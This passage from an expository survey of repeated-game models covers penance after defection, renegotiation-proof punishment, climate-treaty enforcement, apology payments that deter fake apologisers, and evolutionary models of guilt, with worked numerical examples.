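Farrell and Maskin's plan also has rules for further offences. If the offender defects during the penance, the penance restarts. If the victim fails to punish, the offender's penance ends and the victim must do penance instead. In the prisoner's dilemma the victim hardly needs this threat, because punishing already gives a higher payoff than forgiving.

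They also give a general condition for two-player games. Suppose that the players want to sustain an agreement that gives each a certain average payoff. For each player who might offend, there must be a pair of moves that meets two requirements:

- The offender gets less than its agreed average, even if it makes its best reply to the victim's move.
- The victim gets at least its own agreed average.

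If such pairs exist, the agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof for sufficiently patient players. The condition is also almost necessary, because without such pairs an agreement can have this property only in borderline cases where the offender's best reply earns exactly the offender's average payoff under the agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation by the offender and defection by the victim meet both requirements. The offender can earn at most 1 point against a defecting victim, less than the agreed 3, and the victim earns 5 when the offender cooperates. Mutual defection meets only the first requirement, because the victim earns just 1. Penance is also strongly renegotiation-proof, because its payoffs lie between (0, 5) and (3, 3), and no other way of playing gives both players more.

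In other games, the available punishments are less suitable. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that collude to share a market. If the firms compete by choosing quantities, the victim can supply most of the market while the offender limits its output, and collusion survives as long as each firm's normal share of the profits is more than a ninth. If they compete by price, the offender can slightly undercut whatever price the victim charges, so the victim cannot easily profit while the offender suffers. The normal share each firm needs is then almost a third.

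Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that renegotiation is as great a threat as this work assumes. They point out that someone has to propose forgetting the offence, and that the other player can refuse. If the players' social norm punishes the proposal and rewards the refusal, nobody will make the proposal. They compare this to a bribe, which a person may be rewarded for rejecting and exposing. In their model, players can sustain some punishments that hurt them both, so weak renegotiation-proofness rules out too much. But their argument requires a norm strong enough to make players refuse an offer that would benefit both, while penance relies only on the victim's interest in the next few rounds.

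### How long the penance should last

Penance must lower the offender's payoff enough to deter deliberate defection, but not so much that the offender refuses it. Contrite tit-for-tat requires one round of penance. With the usual payoffs, this deters defection only if w is at least 2/3. Two rounds can deter it in a somewhat shorter relationship.

When w = 0.6, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 points. An offender who accepts one round of penance gets 0 in that round and then returns to cooperation, for an expected total of 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5. Two rounds of penance reduce that total to 0.6 × 0.6 × 7.5 = 2.7. An offender who never accepts penance gets 1 point a round, for an expected total of 2.5. The table gives the same calculations for w = 0.5.

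| w | Rounds of penance | Always cooperating | Defecting once, then doing penance | Accepting penance after a defection | Refusing it for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 5 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 7.5 | 5 + 0.6 × 2.7 = 6.62 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.75 | 1.5 | 2 |

At w = 0.6, one round of penance is too weak to deter defection, because a player gains 0.2 points by defecting and then doing penance. Two rounds make defection unprofitable, and the offender still accepts them because accepting is worth 2.7 points and refusing is worth 2.5. Delaying the penance by a round is worth slightly less than accepting it at once, at 1 + 0.6 × 2.7 = 2.62. Three rounds would be worth only 1.62, so the offender would refuse.

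At w = 0.5, one round of penance is again too weak, but two rounds are now so harsh that the offender refuses them. Both players then defect in every round. Penance was meant to avoid this mutual punishment, which both would rather abandon.

Farrell and Maskin nevertheless report that renegotiation-proof plans can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at the same discount factors as other subgame-perfect plans. With the usual payoffs, this means any w of at least 1/2. Below about 0.58, the players have to leave the length of the penance partly to chance. At w = 0.5, they can draw lots after the first round, with a one-in-three chance of returning to cooperation and a two-in-three chance of a second round of penance. The penance is then worth 0.5 × (1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3) = 2 points to the offender when it begins, which is just low enough to deter defection and just high enough for the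 offender to accept.

Longer relationships allow a wider choice of penances. At w = 0.9, any penance from one to ten rounds deters defection and remains acceptable to the offender. A one-round penance restores cooperation fastest, but the victim would prefer ten rounds.

### Unequal players

These calculations assume that both players have the same payoffs and are equally patient. In *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026) study pairs who differ in one or both respects. The punishment in their model is limited retaliation, not penance. After a first defection, both players defect for a set number of rounds and then resume cooperation. After a second, they defect until the end of the game.

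The retaliation must last long enough that the offender gains nothing by defecting, but leave enough rounds that the victim would rather resume cooperating than defect itself. Its minimum length therefore depends on the offender's temptation and patience, and its maximum length on the victim's.

In one example, the game lasts 20 rounds. Each player gets 10 in a round if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets 1. One player values a payoff in the next round at 90% of a payoff now, and the other at only 45%. One round of retaliation is enough to deter the patient player, but deterring the impatient one takes three. In another example, the players are equally patient, but one gets 16 from defecting alone and the other gets 11. Deterring the more tempted player takes at least two rounds of retaliation, and deterring the other takes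 one. Punishing both players identically would therefore be too lenient for one or longer than necessary for the other.

Because the players know when the game will end, either can gain 5 points in the first example by defecting in the last round. Parilina and colleagues therefore look for approximate equilibria, in which players may pass up small gains. The gain is worth 0.675 points when discounted to the first round, but a player who reaches the last round can still gain the full 5.

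Limited retaliation is also open to renegotiation, since each round gives the victim 3 instead of 10. Penance would give the victim 15, but it might not work on the impatient player. In an open-ended game with the same payoffs, that player would lose 0.45 × 9 = 4.05 points from one round of penance, less than the 5 it gains by defecting. Two rounds would deter the defection, but the player would do better to refuse them, since accepting is worth about 5.1 points and refusing for good is worth about 5.5. As in the example with w = 0.5, no whole number of rounds is both harsh enough and acceptable.

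### Penance in climate agreements

Economists have applied penance to climate treaties, which have no world government to enforce them. Each country pays for its own emission cuts, but all countries share the benefit. Suppose one country's cut costs it 10.5 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country is then 9.5 better off not cutting, but if 11 countries cut, each gains 11 − 10.5 = 0.5.

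If a member of the treaty fails to cut, the others can demand that it cut in the next period while they stop. But a country that stops cutting also harms its fellow victims. In a treaty of 11 countries, each victim gets 1 during the punishment, from the offender's cut alone, which is better than the 0.5 it gets from ordinary cooperation. In a treaty of 12, ordinary cooperation brings each country 1.5, so the victims would rather forgive. A single treaty enforced this way can therefore have at most 11 members, however many countries there are.

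In *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (2006), Asheim, Froyn and colleagues propose two regional treaties with a rule called Regional Penance. If a country falls short, only the other members in its own region stop cutting emissions while it makes amends. With the costs and benefits above, each region can sustain a treaty of 11 countries, which doubles the total to 22.

A later rule limits the number of punishers. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, describe how Froyn and Hovi used it to sustain a treaty that every country joins. In an example with 100 countries, the rule calls for ten to stop cutting emissions after an offence. Each punisher then gets a payoff of 90 instead of the usual 89.5, and the offender loses 10, slightly more than the 9.5 it gained by offending. Nine punishers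 would be too few to deter the offence. With eleven, each would get only 89 and would prefer to forgive.

In these models a country either cuts its emissions or does not. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, instead let countries choose how much to emit, and find that an efficient treaty can still be renegotiation-proof if countries are patient enough. Slow detection makes this harder, because a later punishment weighs less in a country's decision. Fujita and Takashima note that the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years, and that under its reporting rules a shortfall would be discovered no earlier than two to three years after the period ended.

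Heitzig and colleagues make the penance proportional to the offence. A country's new obligation is its normal target plus a multiple of the difference between its own shortfall and the average shortfall. In their example, three gardeners share their harvest equally, and one plants three square metres too few, so the average shortfall is one square metre. If the multiple is two, the offender must plant four square metres more than usual the next year, and each of the others may plant two fewer.

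The total stays at its best level, so no change of plan can benefit everyone. Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, by contrast, a country had to make up 1.3 times its shortfall while the others carried on as usual. Heitzig and colleagues object that the total would then exceed the best level, giving every country a reason to renegotiate. A country that never met its obligations would also escape any real penalty.

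These results show what self-interested countries could sustain, not how governments have behaved. Heitzig and colleagues also assume that every country's contribution becomes public after each period.

### False accusations and honest disagreements

If victims profit from penance, players have a reason to allege offences that never happened. At w = 0.6, a player who persuades its partner to do two rounds of undeserved penance expects 5 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.36 × 7.5 = 10.7 points, compared with 7.5 from cooperation. Farrell and Maskin rule out such false claims by assuming that both players observe all past moves. Where the facts are harder to establish, penance still protects victims from offenders, but it can also reward false accusations.

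A long penance can leave the victim of a real offence better off than if the offence had not happened. At w = 0.9, a victim who suffers a defection and then receives one round of penance expects 28.8 points in total, slightly less than the 30 it would have had without the offence. With two rounds it expects 30.4, so it might try to provoke its partner's mistakes. This is another reason to choose the shortest penance that deters defection.

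Honest disagreement also does more damage when the penance is longer. Suppose each offence requires two rounds of penance, and A misreads B's cooperation as defection. A defects in the next round to punish B, who cooperates and regards A's move as a new offence. In the following round, A defects because it believes B still owes a second round, and B defects because it believes A owes two. Each thinks the other has refused to do penance, so both records restart the penance. They earn 1 point a round from then on, while contrite tit-for-tat players in the same position take turns defecting and average 2.5. An agreement to forget the past would help both players here, even though the possibility of such agreements weakens deterrence elsewhere.

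These models leave out another form of renegotiation, in which the offender pays the victim to waive the penance. At w = 0.6, the offender loses 4.8 points from two rounds of penance compared with immediate cooperation, while the victim gains only 3.2. If players can transfer points, both would prefer any payment between these amounts to the penance. If the offender can bargain the victim down to 3.2, deliberate defection brings 5 + 0.6 × (7.5 − 3.2) = 7.58 points, slightly more than the 7.5 from cooperating. A payment above about 3.33 removes this gain.

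## Apology payments in models of broken agreements

An offender can pay the victim at once instead of doing penance in later rounds. Suppose that two players in a donation game have b = 2 and c = 1, and that one defects by accident. Together they earn 1 point in that round instead of 2. If the offender shows contrition, the victim defects in the next round and the pair loses another point. If the offender gives the victim points, both can cooperate again immediately, and the transfer doesn't change their combined score. A payment therefore repairs cooperation faster than contrition does. But a player might also defect on purpose and then pay, so the result depends on the size of the payment.

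### An earlier model

*Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) describes contrition as an inefficient way to apologise and proposes a model with an explicit payment. In the main strategy, a player suggests before the first round that both cooperate throughout, and pays a cost ε to arrange this agreement. A player who later defects can apologise by paying the partner γ, and the agreement continues. A defector who refuses pays a penalty δ, and the two stop playing.

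Some defectors in the model refuse every agreement. Others accept, defect and never apologise. Fake apologisers, whom Han and colleagues call fake committers, accept the agreement, defect in every round and pay γ each time.

Han and colleagues calculated how much of the time a population of 100 would spend using each strategy. Games lasted ten rounds on average, 5% of moves went wrong, and the parameters were b = 2, c = 1, ε = 1, γ = 2 and δ = 2.5. The population used the honest strategy 75% of the time. When they removed the agreement and its penalty, the population consisted of honest apologisers 23% of the time and of defectors who never apologised 48% of the time.

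This comparison probably exaggerates the need for a penalty. If play stops after a defection without an apology, the defector earns 2 points once and then nothing, while two honest players earn about 10 points each. But the paper's payoff formulas give the defector about 1.05 points per round over the whole game, which seems possible only if the pair keeps returning to cooperation after each break.

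### The 2015 model

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, extend this model and specify what players do after an agreement fails. They again study 100 players in a repeated donation game. The standard values are b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25, δ = 4 and w = 0.9, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. With probability α, a player makes the opposite of its intended move.

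A player can propose agreements, accept other players' proposals or refuse all agreements. Two proposers share the cost ε, and a player who only accepts pays none of it. Each strategy also specifies whether the player intends to cooperate under an agreement and whether, without one, it always cooperates, always defects, plays tit-for-tat or does the opposite of its partner's last move. This makes 20 strategies before apologies are added.

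As in the earlier model, players tend to copy others who earned more. The results are the shares of time the population would spend with each strategy.

*Thinking Outside the Box*, a blog post about the paper, gives a household example. Two children agree to clean their cat's litter box on alternate days, and a child who misses a day loses fifty cents of allowance to the other. Each missed day makes the other child less willing to clean, and the agreement collapses within two weeks. In the model, c is the effort of cleaning and δ is the fifty cents. An apology would be a payment that the child who forgot makes to keep the agreement going.

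In *When Apology Is Sincere, Cooperation Evolves, Even When Mistakes Occur Frequently*, Lenaerts, Han and colleagues model the apology as a replacement for the fine. A defector owes the fine, δ, only if it does not apologise. The post wrongly describes the apology as an addition to the fine.

### Revenge when nobody can apologise

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues first model agreements without apologies. Any defection then ends the agreement, and the defector pays δ. The most successful players propose agreements, keep them, and defect for the rest of the game once an agreement breaks. The researchers call this revenge. When one move in ten goes wrong, the population uses this strategy 38% of the time, and no other strategy more than 12%.

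Tit-for-tat was the leading strategy without agreements when errors were rare. Once agreements were added, players who always defected after a broken agreement did better than those who went back to tit-for-tat.

The researchers also tried versions in which players leave the game when a partner refuses an agreement, when an agreement breaks, or in both cases. The table shows the combined share of all honest proposers, whatever they do outside an agreement, calculated from the results in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' supplement.

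| When players leave the game | Honest proposers, one move in 1,000 wrong | Honest proposers, one move in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% |
| Only if the partner refuses an agreement | 53% | 44% |
| Only if the agreement breaks | 46% | 18% |
| In both cases | 36% | 11% |

When errors are frequent, honest proposers do much worse if they must leave after an agreement is broken than if they can stay and defect. Leaving gives a payoff of zero, as does mutual defection in a donation game. The advantage of staying must therefore come from partners who still cooperate after the break, on purpose or by accident.

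Revenge limits defection, but it also takes up many rounds in which players could have cooperated. If each player errs in one move out of ten, both cooperate in 81% of rounds. An agreement between two honest players then lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.81 × 0.9), or 3.7 rounds out of ten. With one error in a hundred, it lasts 8.5 rounds. In the most favourable version of the model, cooperation reached about 60%.

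### What apologies change

In the next version, a defector can pay γ to the victim, who always forgives, and the agreement continues. Two honest players who both apologise can now keep their agreement for the whole game. If each defects by mistake about once in ten rounds, each pays γ about as often as they receive it, so the payments cancel out on average, however large γ is.

Players who proposed agreements, kept them and apologised for their mistakes became the most successful when γ was at least c, and did best when γ lay between c and δ. Even when one move in ten went wrong, cooperation was much higher than with revenge alone. With fewer errors the pattern was the same, but apologising gave a smaller advantage over revenge because players had fewer mistakes to apologise for.

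When γ was below c, fake apologisers took over because they earned more and other players copied them. Cooperation fell below the level without apologies, because a small apology payment lets a defector avoid the penalty. Without apologies, a player who defects on an honest partner gains 2 points but loses 4 to the penalty. With an apology payment of 0.5, the player makes a net gain of 1.5 points and can do the same in the next round.

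The researchers also tested free apologies, which amount to forgiving some defections without payment. Forgiving players did better than unforgiving ones only when the benefit of cooperation was at least about three times its cost. At lower benefits, players did worse the more often they forgave.

### Why the payment must exceed the cost of cooperating

The threshold at γ = c follows from the payoffs in a single round. Suppose no moves go wrong, both players propose agreements, and both apologise whenever they defect. Each pays ε/2, which does not affect the comparison.

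| Player and partner | Payoff in a round | If γ = 0.5 | If γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, facing honest | b − c | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, facing fake | γ − c | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fake, facing honest | b − γ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fake, facing fake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An honest player who meets a fake loses c by cooperating, gets no benefit and receives the apology payment γ. The fake gets the benefit b without cooperating but pays γ. Two fakes produce no benefits, and their payments to each other cancel out.

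If the two types are equally common, the honest type earns more on average when

(b − c) + (γ − c) > b − γ.

Subtracting b from both sides and collecting the γ terms gives 2γ > 2c, or γ > c. Game theorists say that the honest strategy is then risk-dominant. At γ = 0.5, honest players average 0.25 points a round and fakes 0.75. At γ = 1.5, these averages are reversed. (The paper's Methods section prints the fake proposer's payoff against an honest player with a plus sign before γ. This must be a misprint, since the stated threshold follows only with a minus.)

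The threshold arises because a player saves c by defecting but pays γ to apologise. If γ is larger than c, each deliberate defection loses money, even against a partner who always forgives. This holds in every round, so the length of the relationship does not matter as long as the defector pays.

The payment in this model is therefore closer to a fine than to a costly signal. It works because it makes defection unprofitable; the victim learns nothing from it and forgives everyone.

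In games with other payoffs, honest players may do better than fakes when the two are equally common but still be open to invasion. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, honest players do better at equal numbers when γ > 1.5. But a fake who meets an honest partner earns 5 − γ, which is more than the 3 points from cooperation until γ reaches 2. When γ is between 1.5 and 2, fakes would do worse than honest players in an evenly divided population but could still invade one that was almost entirely honest. In the donation game, the threshold is the same for both populations.

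### Fakes who only accept agreements

A fake apologiser can save the cost of arranging agreements by waiting for someone else to propose one. An honest proposer who meets such a player pays the whole of ε and earns γ − c − ε, while the fake earns b − γ. Two honest proposers each earn b − c − ε/2. When two of these fakes meet, nobody proposes an agreement, so both defect and earn zero. The honest type has the advantage when

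(b − c − ε/2) + (γ − c − ε) > b − γ,

which gives γ > c + 3ε/4. The payoffs in the Methods section of the 2015 paper confirm this. With ε = 0.25, the apology would have to cost more than about 1.19 instead of 1.

However, this calculation compares the cost of an agreement with the payoffs of one round, although players pay ε only once per game. Han and colleagues' earlier model spreads the cost over the whole game. Without errors, its condition is γ > c + 3ε(1 − w)/4. At w = 0.9 the threshold is about 1.02, so fakes who let others propose barely raise the necessary payment in a long relationship.

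Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, simulated 1,000 players and allowed several strategies to coexist, which the 2015 method did not. When the apology payment (γ) was at or below about the cost of cooperating (c), free-riders who accepted agreements but never proposed them took over. In repeated games, even honest players who left the proposing to others made it harder for proposers to keep out defectors.

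### How large a payment is too large

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues summarise the right apology payment, γ, as more than c and less than δ. But the upper limit is less sharp than the lower one. With δ = 4 and one move in ten going wrong, apologisers remained dominant until γ reached about 7. Above that, revenge was again the better strategy.

An offender may have good reason to pay more than the penalty, because an apology also preserves the agreement. At w = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points to each player if there are no further errors. An offender who refuses to apologise loses those 9 points as well as the 4-point penalty, so it should be willing to pay up to 13 points.

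Players who refuse to apologise become successful at a lower apology payment than that. Such a player receives γ when a partner who apologises makes a mistake, but pays only δ for its own mistakes. As γ rises above δ, the player's gain from this difference eventually outweighs the loss of future cooperation.

The victim's incentives suggest a lower cap on the payment, though the model does not include one. A victim who receives an apology earns γ − c in that round, compared with b − c from mutual cooperation. If γ is larger than b, the victim does better than if the partner had cooperated. With b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 3, for example, the victim earns 2 points instead of 1 each time the partner defects. Such a victim has a reason to provoke mistakes or invent them, as with a long penance. A payment between c and b is safer where players can dispute the facts.

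### When players set their own terms

In the versions described so far, the apology payment, γ, is the same for every player. In a further version, each player has its own γ and a minimum payment, τ, that it requires before it forgives. The researchers included only strategies that defect outside agreements, since these had dominated the earlier results.

Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. Two such players reject each other's apologies, so their agreement ends with the first mistake. Players who paid very large amounts also tended to die out. Successful payments were in roughly the same range as before, and with more frequent errors the population settled on a narrower set of values. Apologies mattered less when the benefit of cooperation was barely larger than its cost.

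This version is better evidence for a minimum payment than the first, because no rule sets the amount in advance. Players who accept too little attract fake apologisers and earn less. But a player still applies the same minimum to every apology, however many times the partner has defected before.

### Forgiveness without memory

In the model, the victim forgives the fourth defection as readily as the first. A victim who remembered earlier rounds could quickly recognise a fake apologiser, who defects in nearly every round. Even when one move in ten goes wrong, an honest player defects three times in a row by accident in only one of every thousand three-round sequences.

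This makes a high price more important than it might be in practice. If victims stopped forgiving after a few apologies, a player could not profit for long from a price slightly below c. A population needs γ > c if the payment alone must stop abuse.

The assumption of automatic forgiveness also leaves out a victim's possible temptation to reject the apology and claim the penalty. With γ = 1.5 and δ = 4, the victim would gain 2.5 points at once by doing so. At w = 0.9, it would lose 9 points of future cooperation, so it should forgive. At w = 0.5, it would lose only 1 point, so it would do better to end the agreement. A large penalty can therefore discourage forgiveness in short relationships.

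### Unnoticed and imagined defections

In the 2015 model, players can make mistakes in their own actions but always see correctly what others do. If victims instead noticed only a fraction q of defections, a fake who apologised only when caught would pay an average of qγ per defection. Defection would then be unprofitable only if γ were larger than c/q. If victims noticed half of all defections, for example, the apology would have to cost more than twice as much as cooperating. With b = 2 and c = 1, that means γ must be above 2, which is also the level above which victims profit from offences.

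Misread moves cause a different problem. If B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection, B expects an apology for an offence A knows nothing about. If A refuses to pay, B considers the agreement broken and may also demand the penalty. A could pay to preserve the agreement, but a partner who learned this could collect the apology payment γ repeatedly through false complaints.

### Larger groups

When more than two people cooperate, an offence has several victims. Economists often study group cooperation with a public goods game, in which each member can contribute to a common fund that grows before everyone shares it equally. *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, by Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, models groups that can expel defectors at a cost. Cooperators preferred not to expel defectors, or to expel them only briefly, unless expulsion cost very little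 and there was no fine. The researchers conclude that a society could remain cooperative only if defectors paid to repair the damage immediately after defecting.

This result is preliminary. It comes from a short summary that reports no figures for the group game. Lenaerts and colleagues say their own extension to groups supports the two-player results, but they describe it as work in progress.

The right size for an apology payment is also less obvious in a group. Suppose five people share a fund that triples every contribution. A member who contributes 1 point gets 0.6 back, so withholding it saves 0.4. The other four lose 0.6 points each, or 2.4 in total. A payment of 0.5 would make deliberate defection unprofitable, but the victims would recover only about a fifth of their loss. Whether they would forgive for that amount depends on how much they care about compensation, and this cannot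 be determined from a model in which forgiveness is automatic.

### Agreements without enforcement

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues suggest that apology and forgiveness spare the parties the expense of outside institutions. However, their model still requires some way to make a defector pay δ if it refuses to apologise.

In a long relationship, the loss of future cooperation can replace this penalty. If δ is zero, an honest player who has defected by accident gains from paying γ as long as it is less than the value of the future cooperation it preserves, w(b − c)/(1 − w). The payment must also be larger than c to deter fake apologies. Both conditions can be met whenever w is larger than c/b, which is the same condition as for contrition in the donation game. With b = 2 and c = 1, w, the chance of another round, must be above one half.

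This argument fails if the offender can easily find another partner. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2023) studies whether reputation can make players keep their promises in that case. Its 100 players meet in random pairs and can publicly agree to cooperate, but nobody collects a penalty if one defects. The other players watch, and they think well of a player who cooperates under an agreement and badly of one who defects. They ignore what happens without an agreement.

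The most successful players made agreements only with partners they trusted, and cooperated only under an agreement. In the standard setting, where observers misread one move in a hundred, cooperation exceeded 70% in almost all cases where the benefit was larger than the combined cost of cooperating and making the agreement. Cooperation declined somewhat when the benefit was very large. Players who trusted everyone then became more common because they missed fewer profitable agreements, and this gave fakes more players to exploit.

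Players in this model can recover a good reputation by keeping a later agreement, but a player whom nobody trusts can enter one only if some players make agreements with everybody. With 50 observers who each misread 5% of moves, a player who breaks an agreement has about an 8% chance of losing everyone's trust at once. The model supports the claim that reputation can enforce promises, but it includes no accidental defections or apologies, so it does not test whether reputation can enforce apology payments.

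*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models players who meet only once and have no reputations. Each can first agree to cooperate, then choose to cooperate, defect or leave. The option to leave made players slightly more willing to agree, but as soon as making an agreement cost anything, most players left and cooperation fell almost to zero.

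To restore cooperation, Song and Han added an institution that rewards players who honour an agreement. When mutual cooperation was worth 1 point to each player and leaving was worth 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 for cooperating was enough to make cooperation common. If the institution also rewarded players who left, some made agreements just to collect the reward and leave. Rewarding both groups produced less cooperation, though it could bring higher total payoffs when leaving was valuable and the budget for rewards was small.

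## Guilt as a guarantee that an apology is sincere

In the payment models, players apologise because their strategy requires it. People often apologise because they feel guilty, and guilt seems to work against their interests. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, writes that guilt leads people to make reparations that leave them worse off, to accept or even seek punishment, and to punish themselves. People who express remorse are also more likely to be blamed for the offence, although others then forgive them more readily and punish them less harshly.

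Fear helps an animal escape predators, but it is harder to see how natural selection could favour guilt, which leads people to punish themselves. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) look for a benefit to the guilty person. Guilt could instead have evolved because it benefits groups, but they are wary of explanations in which a trait helps the group and harms the individual.

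Evolutionary game theory models behaviour and cannot directly represent feelings. Rosenstock and O'Connor therefore argue that if a behaviour is advantageous in some environment, and an emotion causes that behaviour in humans, selection in that environment should also favour the emotion. O'Connor had used this reasoning in a 2016 paper, *The evolution of guilt*, to identify three possible benefits of guilt. People who expect to feel guilty may avoid offences that would bring retaliation. They may also stick with a risky joint project when they are tempted by a safer individual gain. After a mistake, guilt may lead them to apologise and so restore cooperation.

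An organism could apologise without feeling anything, so this argument can't show that guilt was necessary. Rosenstock and O'Connor accept this, but since guilt did evolve, they ask only which conditions would have made it worth having.

### A model with fake apologies

In their model, mutual cooperation brings each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each move goes wrong with probability a, and w is again the chance of another round. The population can contain unconditional cooperators, constant defectors and fake apologisers, whom Rosenstock and O'Connor call fakers. It can also contain two strategies that begin by cooperating:

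- Grim-trigger players defect for the rest of the game once their partner defects.
- Guilt-prone players apologise when they defect and forgive a partner whose apology they believe.

A player who apologizes loses k points, which the victim does not receive. Guilt-prone players always believe each other's apologies, but they believe a faker's apology with probability p, which is lower when guilt is harder to fake. A guilt-prone player defects permanently after one apology it does not believe.

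From the payoffs in Rosenstock and O'Connor's appendix, two guilt-prone players can each expect a total of

(2 − a − ak)/(1 − w).

A faker with a guilt-prone partner can expect

(1 + a − (1 − a)k)/(1 − w) + (2 − 4a)/(1 − qw), where q = a + (1 − a)p.

The first part is what the faker would earn if its partner defected throughout. The second is the extra gain from the rounds in which the partner still cooperates. The partner keeps cooperating after each round with probability q, either because it believes the apology or because the faker cooperated by accident.

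Fakers cannot invade a guilt-prone population if the first total is larger than the second. This simplifies to

k > 2(1 − w)/(1 − qw) − 1.

### How cost and difficulty of faking trade off

Suppose apologising loses a player no points and victims believe every apology. With w = 0.95 and one move in a hundred going wrong, two guilt-prone players each expect 39.8 points. A faker expects 59.4 points against a guilt-prone partner, who expects only 0.6, so fakers spread. Once most players are fakers, they mostly meet each other, and two fakers expect only 20.2 points each. If apologising loses a player any points, constant defectors then replace the fakers, because they defect just as often without losing points on apologies.

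When victims believe every apology, q is 1 and the condition becomes k > 1, however long the relationship is. A player gains exactly one point by defecting in this game, so this matches the threshold γ > c for apology payments. If victims disbelieve even a few fake apologies, the minimum k can be much lower. The table gives this minimum for different values of p, again with one move in a hundred going wrong.

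| Share of fake apologies that victims believe | 4 rounds on average (w = 0.75) | 10 rounds (w = 0.9) | 20 rounds (w = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.06 | none |
| 80% | 0.25 | none | none |

In a relationship of 20 rounds, victims can believe nine out of ten fake apologies and still not attract fakers, even if apologies require no sacrifice. A faker has to apologise in almost every round, and it loses all future cooperation the first time a victim doesn't believe it. Guilt-prone players don't run this risk, and they apologise only about once in a hundred rounds.

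The values in the table are low largely because the victim never gives a second chance. Suppose instead that a victim who disbelieves an apology defects for one round and then listens again. A faker would earn about 1 + 2p − k points a round, compared with about 2 for an honest player. If victims believed 95% of fake apologies, a player would have to give up about 0.9 points to apologize, instead of 0.03. The ability to spot a fake is therefore a much weaker safeguard among people who forgive easily.

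### How likely guilt is to spread

Guilt-prone players must also do better than the other strategies. Unconditional cooperators are not a serious threat in a long game, because they never apologise for their accidents and so lose the guilt-prone player's cooperation. Constant defectors cannot invade if the game is long enough. But constant defection is also stable, as is grim trigger if apologising lowers a player's payoff at all. A population could therefore settle on guilt-proneness, constant defection or grim trigger.

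Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated 10,000 populations for each combination of values to estimate how often guilt-prone players would take over. Each population began with random shares of guilt-prone players, fakers, unconditional cooperators and constant defectors. The simulations used w = 0.95 and a 1% error rate, and either guilt-prone players or constant defectors took over.

When victims believed 95% of fake apologies, guilt-prone players won most often if an apology cost 0.4 points. At 90%, the best cost was 0.2 points. Below 90%, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve. The best costs are higher than the minimums in the table, presumably because fakers are often common at the start of a simulation and a higher cost reduces their numbers sooner.

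With p = 0.95 and k = 0.4, two guilt-prone players expect 39.7 points each, and a faker expects 32.5 against a guilt-prone partner. But a guilt-prone player expects only 11.7 against a constant defector, while two constant defectors expect 20.2 each. Guilt-prone players must therefore make up about a third of a population before they earn more than constant defectors.

Much of this disadvantage comes from a questionable assumption in the payoff formulas, that guilt-prone players apologise and lose payoff whenever they defect, even when they are retaliating against a constant defector. If they apologised only for their own accidents, they would need to make up only about 5% of the population. The model may therefore exaggerate how much apologising disadvantages guilt-prone players.

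Rosenstock and O'Connor also let apologies require a larger sacrifice from fakers than from guilt-prone players, since victims might demand more from someone whose remorse looks doubtful. The more fakers had to give up, the more often guilt evolved. Adding grim-trigger players helped guilt when apologies required a small sacrifice, because these players never forgive and so hurt defectors and fakers most. When apologies required a large sacrifice, grim trigger was successful enough to make guilt less likely to evolve.

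Guilt-prone players in the model succeed only because they both apologise and forgive those who apologise. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare this to a secret handshake, by which members of a group recognise each other, but they do not explain how the two tendencies came to be linked.

### Guilt as a self-imposed loss

Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues modelled guilt differently in 2017, as a penalty that players impose on themselves. Each player counts its own offences and feels guilty when the count reaches that player's threshold. It must then give up some of its payoff to reduce the guilt, either by apologising or by punishing itself. A player with an infinite threshold never feels guilty. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes the same approach and adds that an apology need not benefit the victim.

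Pereira and colleagues compared two kinds of guilt. Players with non-social guilt feel guilty after defecting, whatever their partner does or feels. Players with social guilt feel it unless their partner tried to harm them and feels no guilt. Cooperation emerged only with social guilt, because constant defectors exploited players who felt guilty regardless.

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, put both kinds of guilt into the same population. Feeling guilty lowers a player's payoff by k, and social guilt lowers it by a further m because the player has to find out what its partner feels.

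Players in the model never defect by accident. Those who can feel guilty defect on purpose in the first round, and guilt may then lead them to cooperate. The model is therefore better evidence about how guilt reforms deliberate defectors than about how it repairs cooperation after a mistake.

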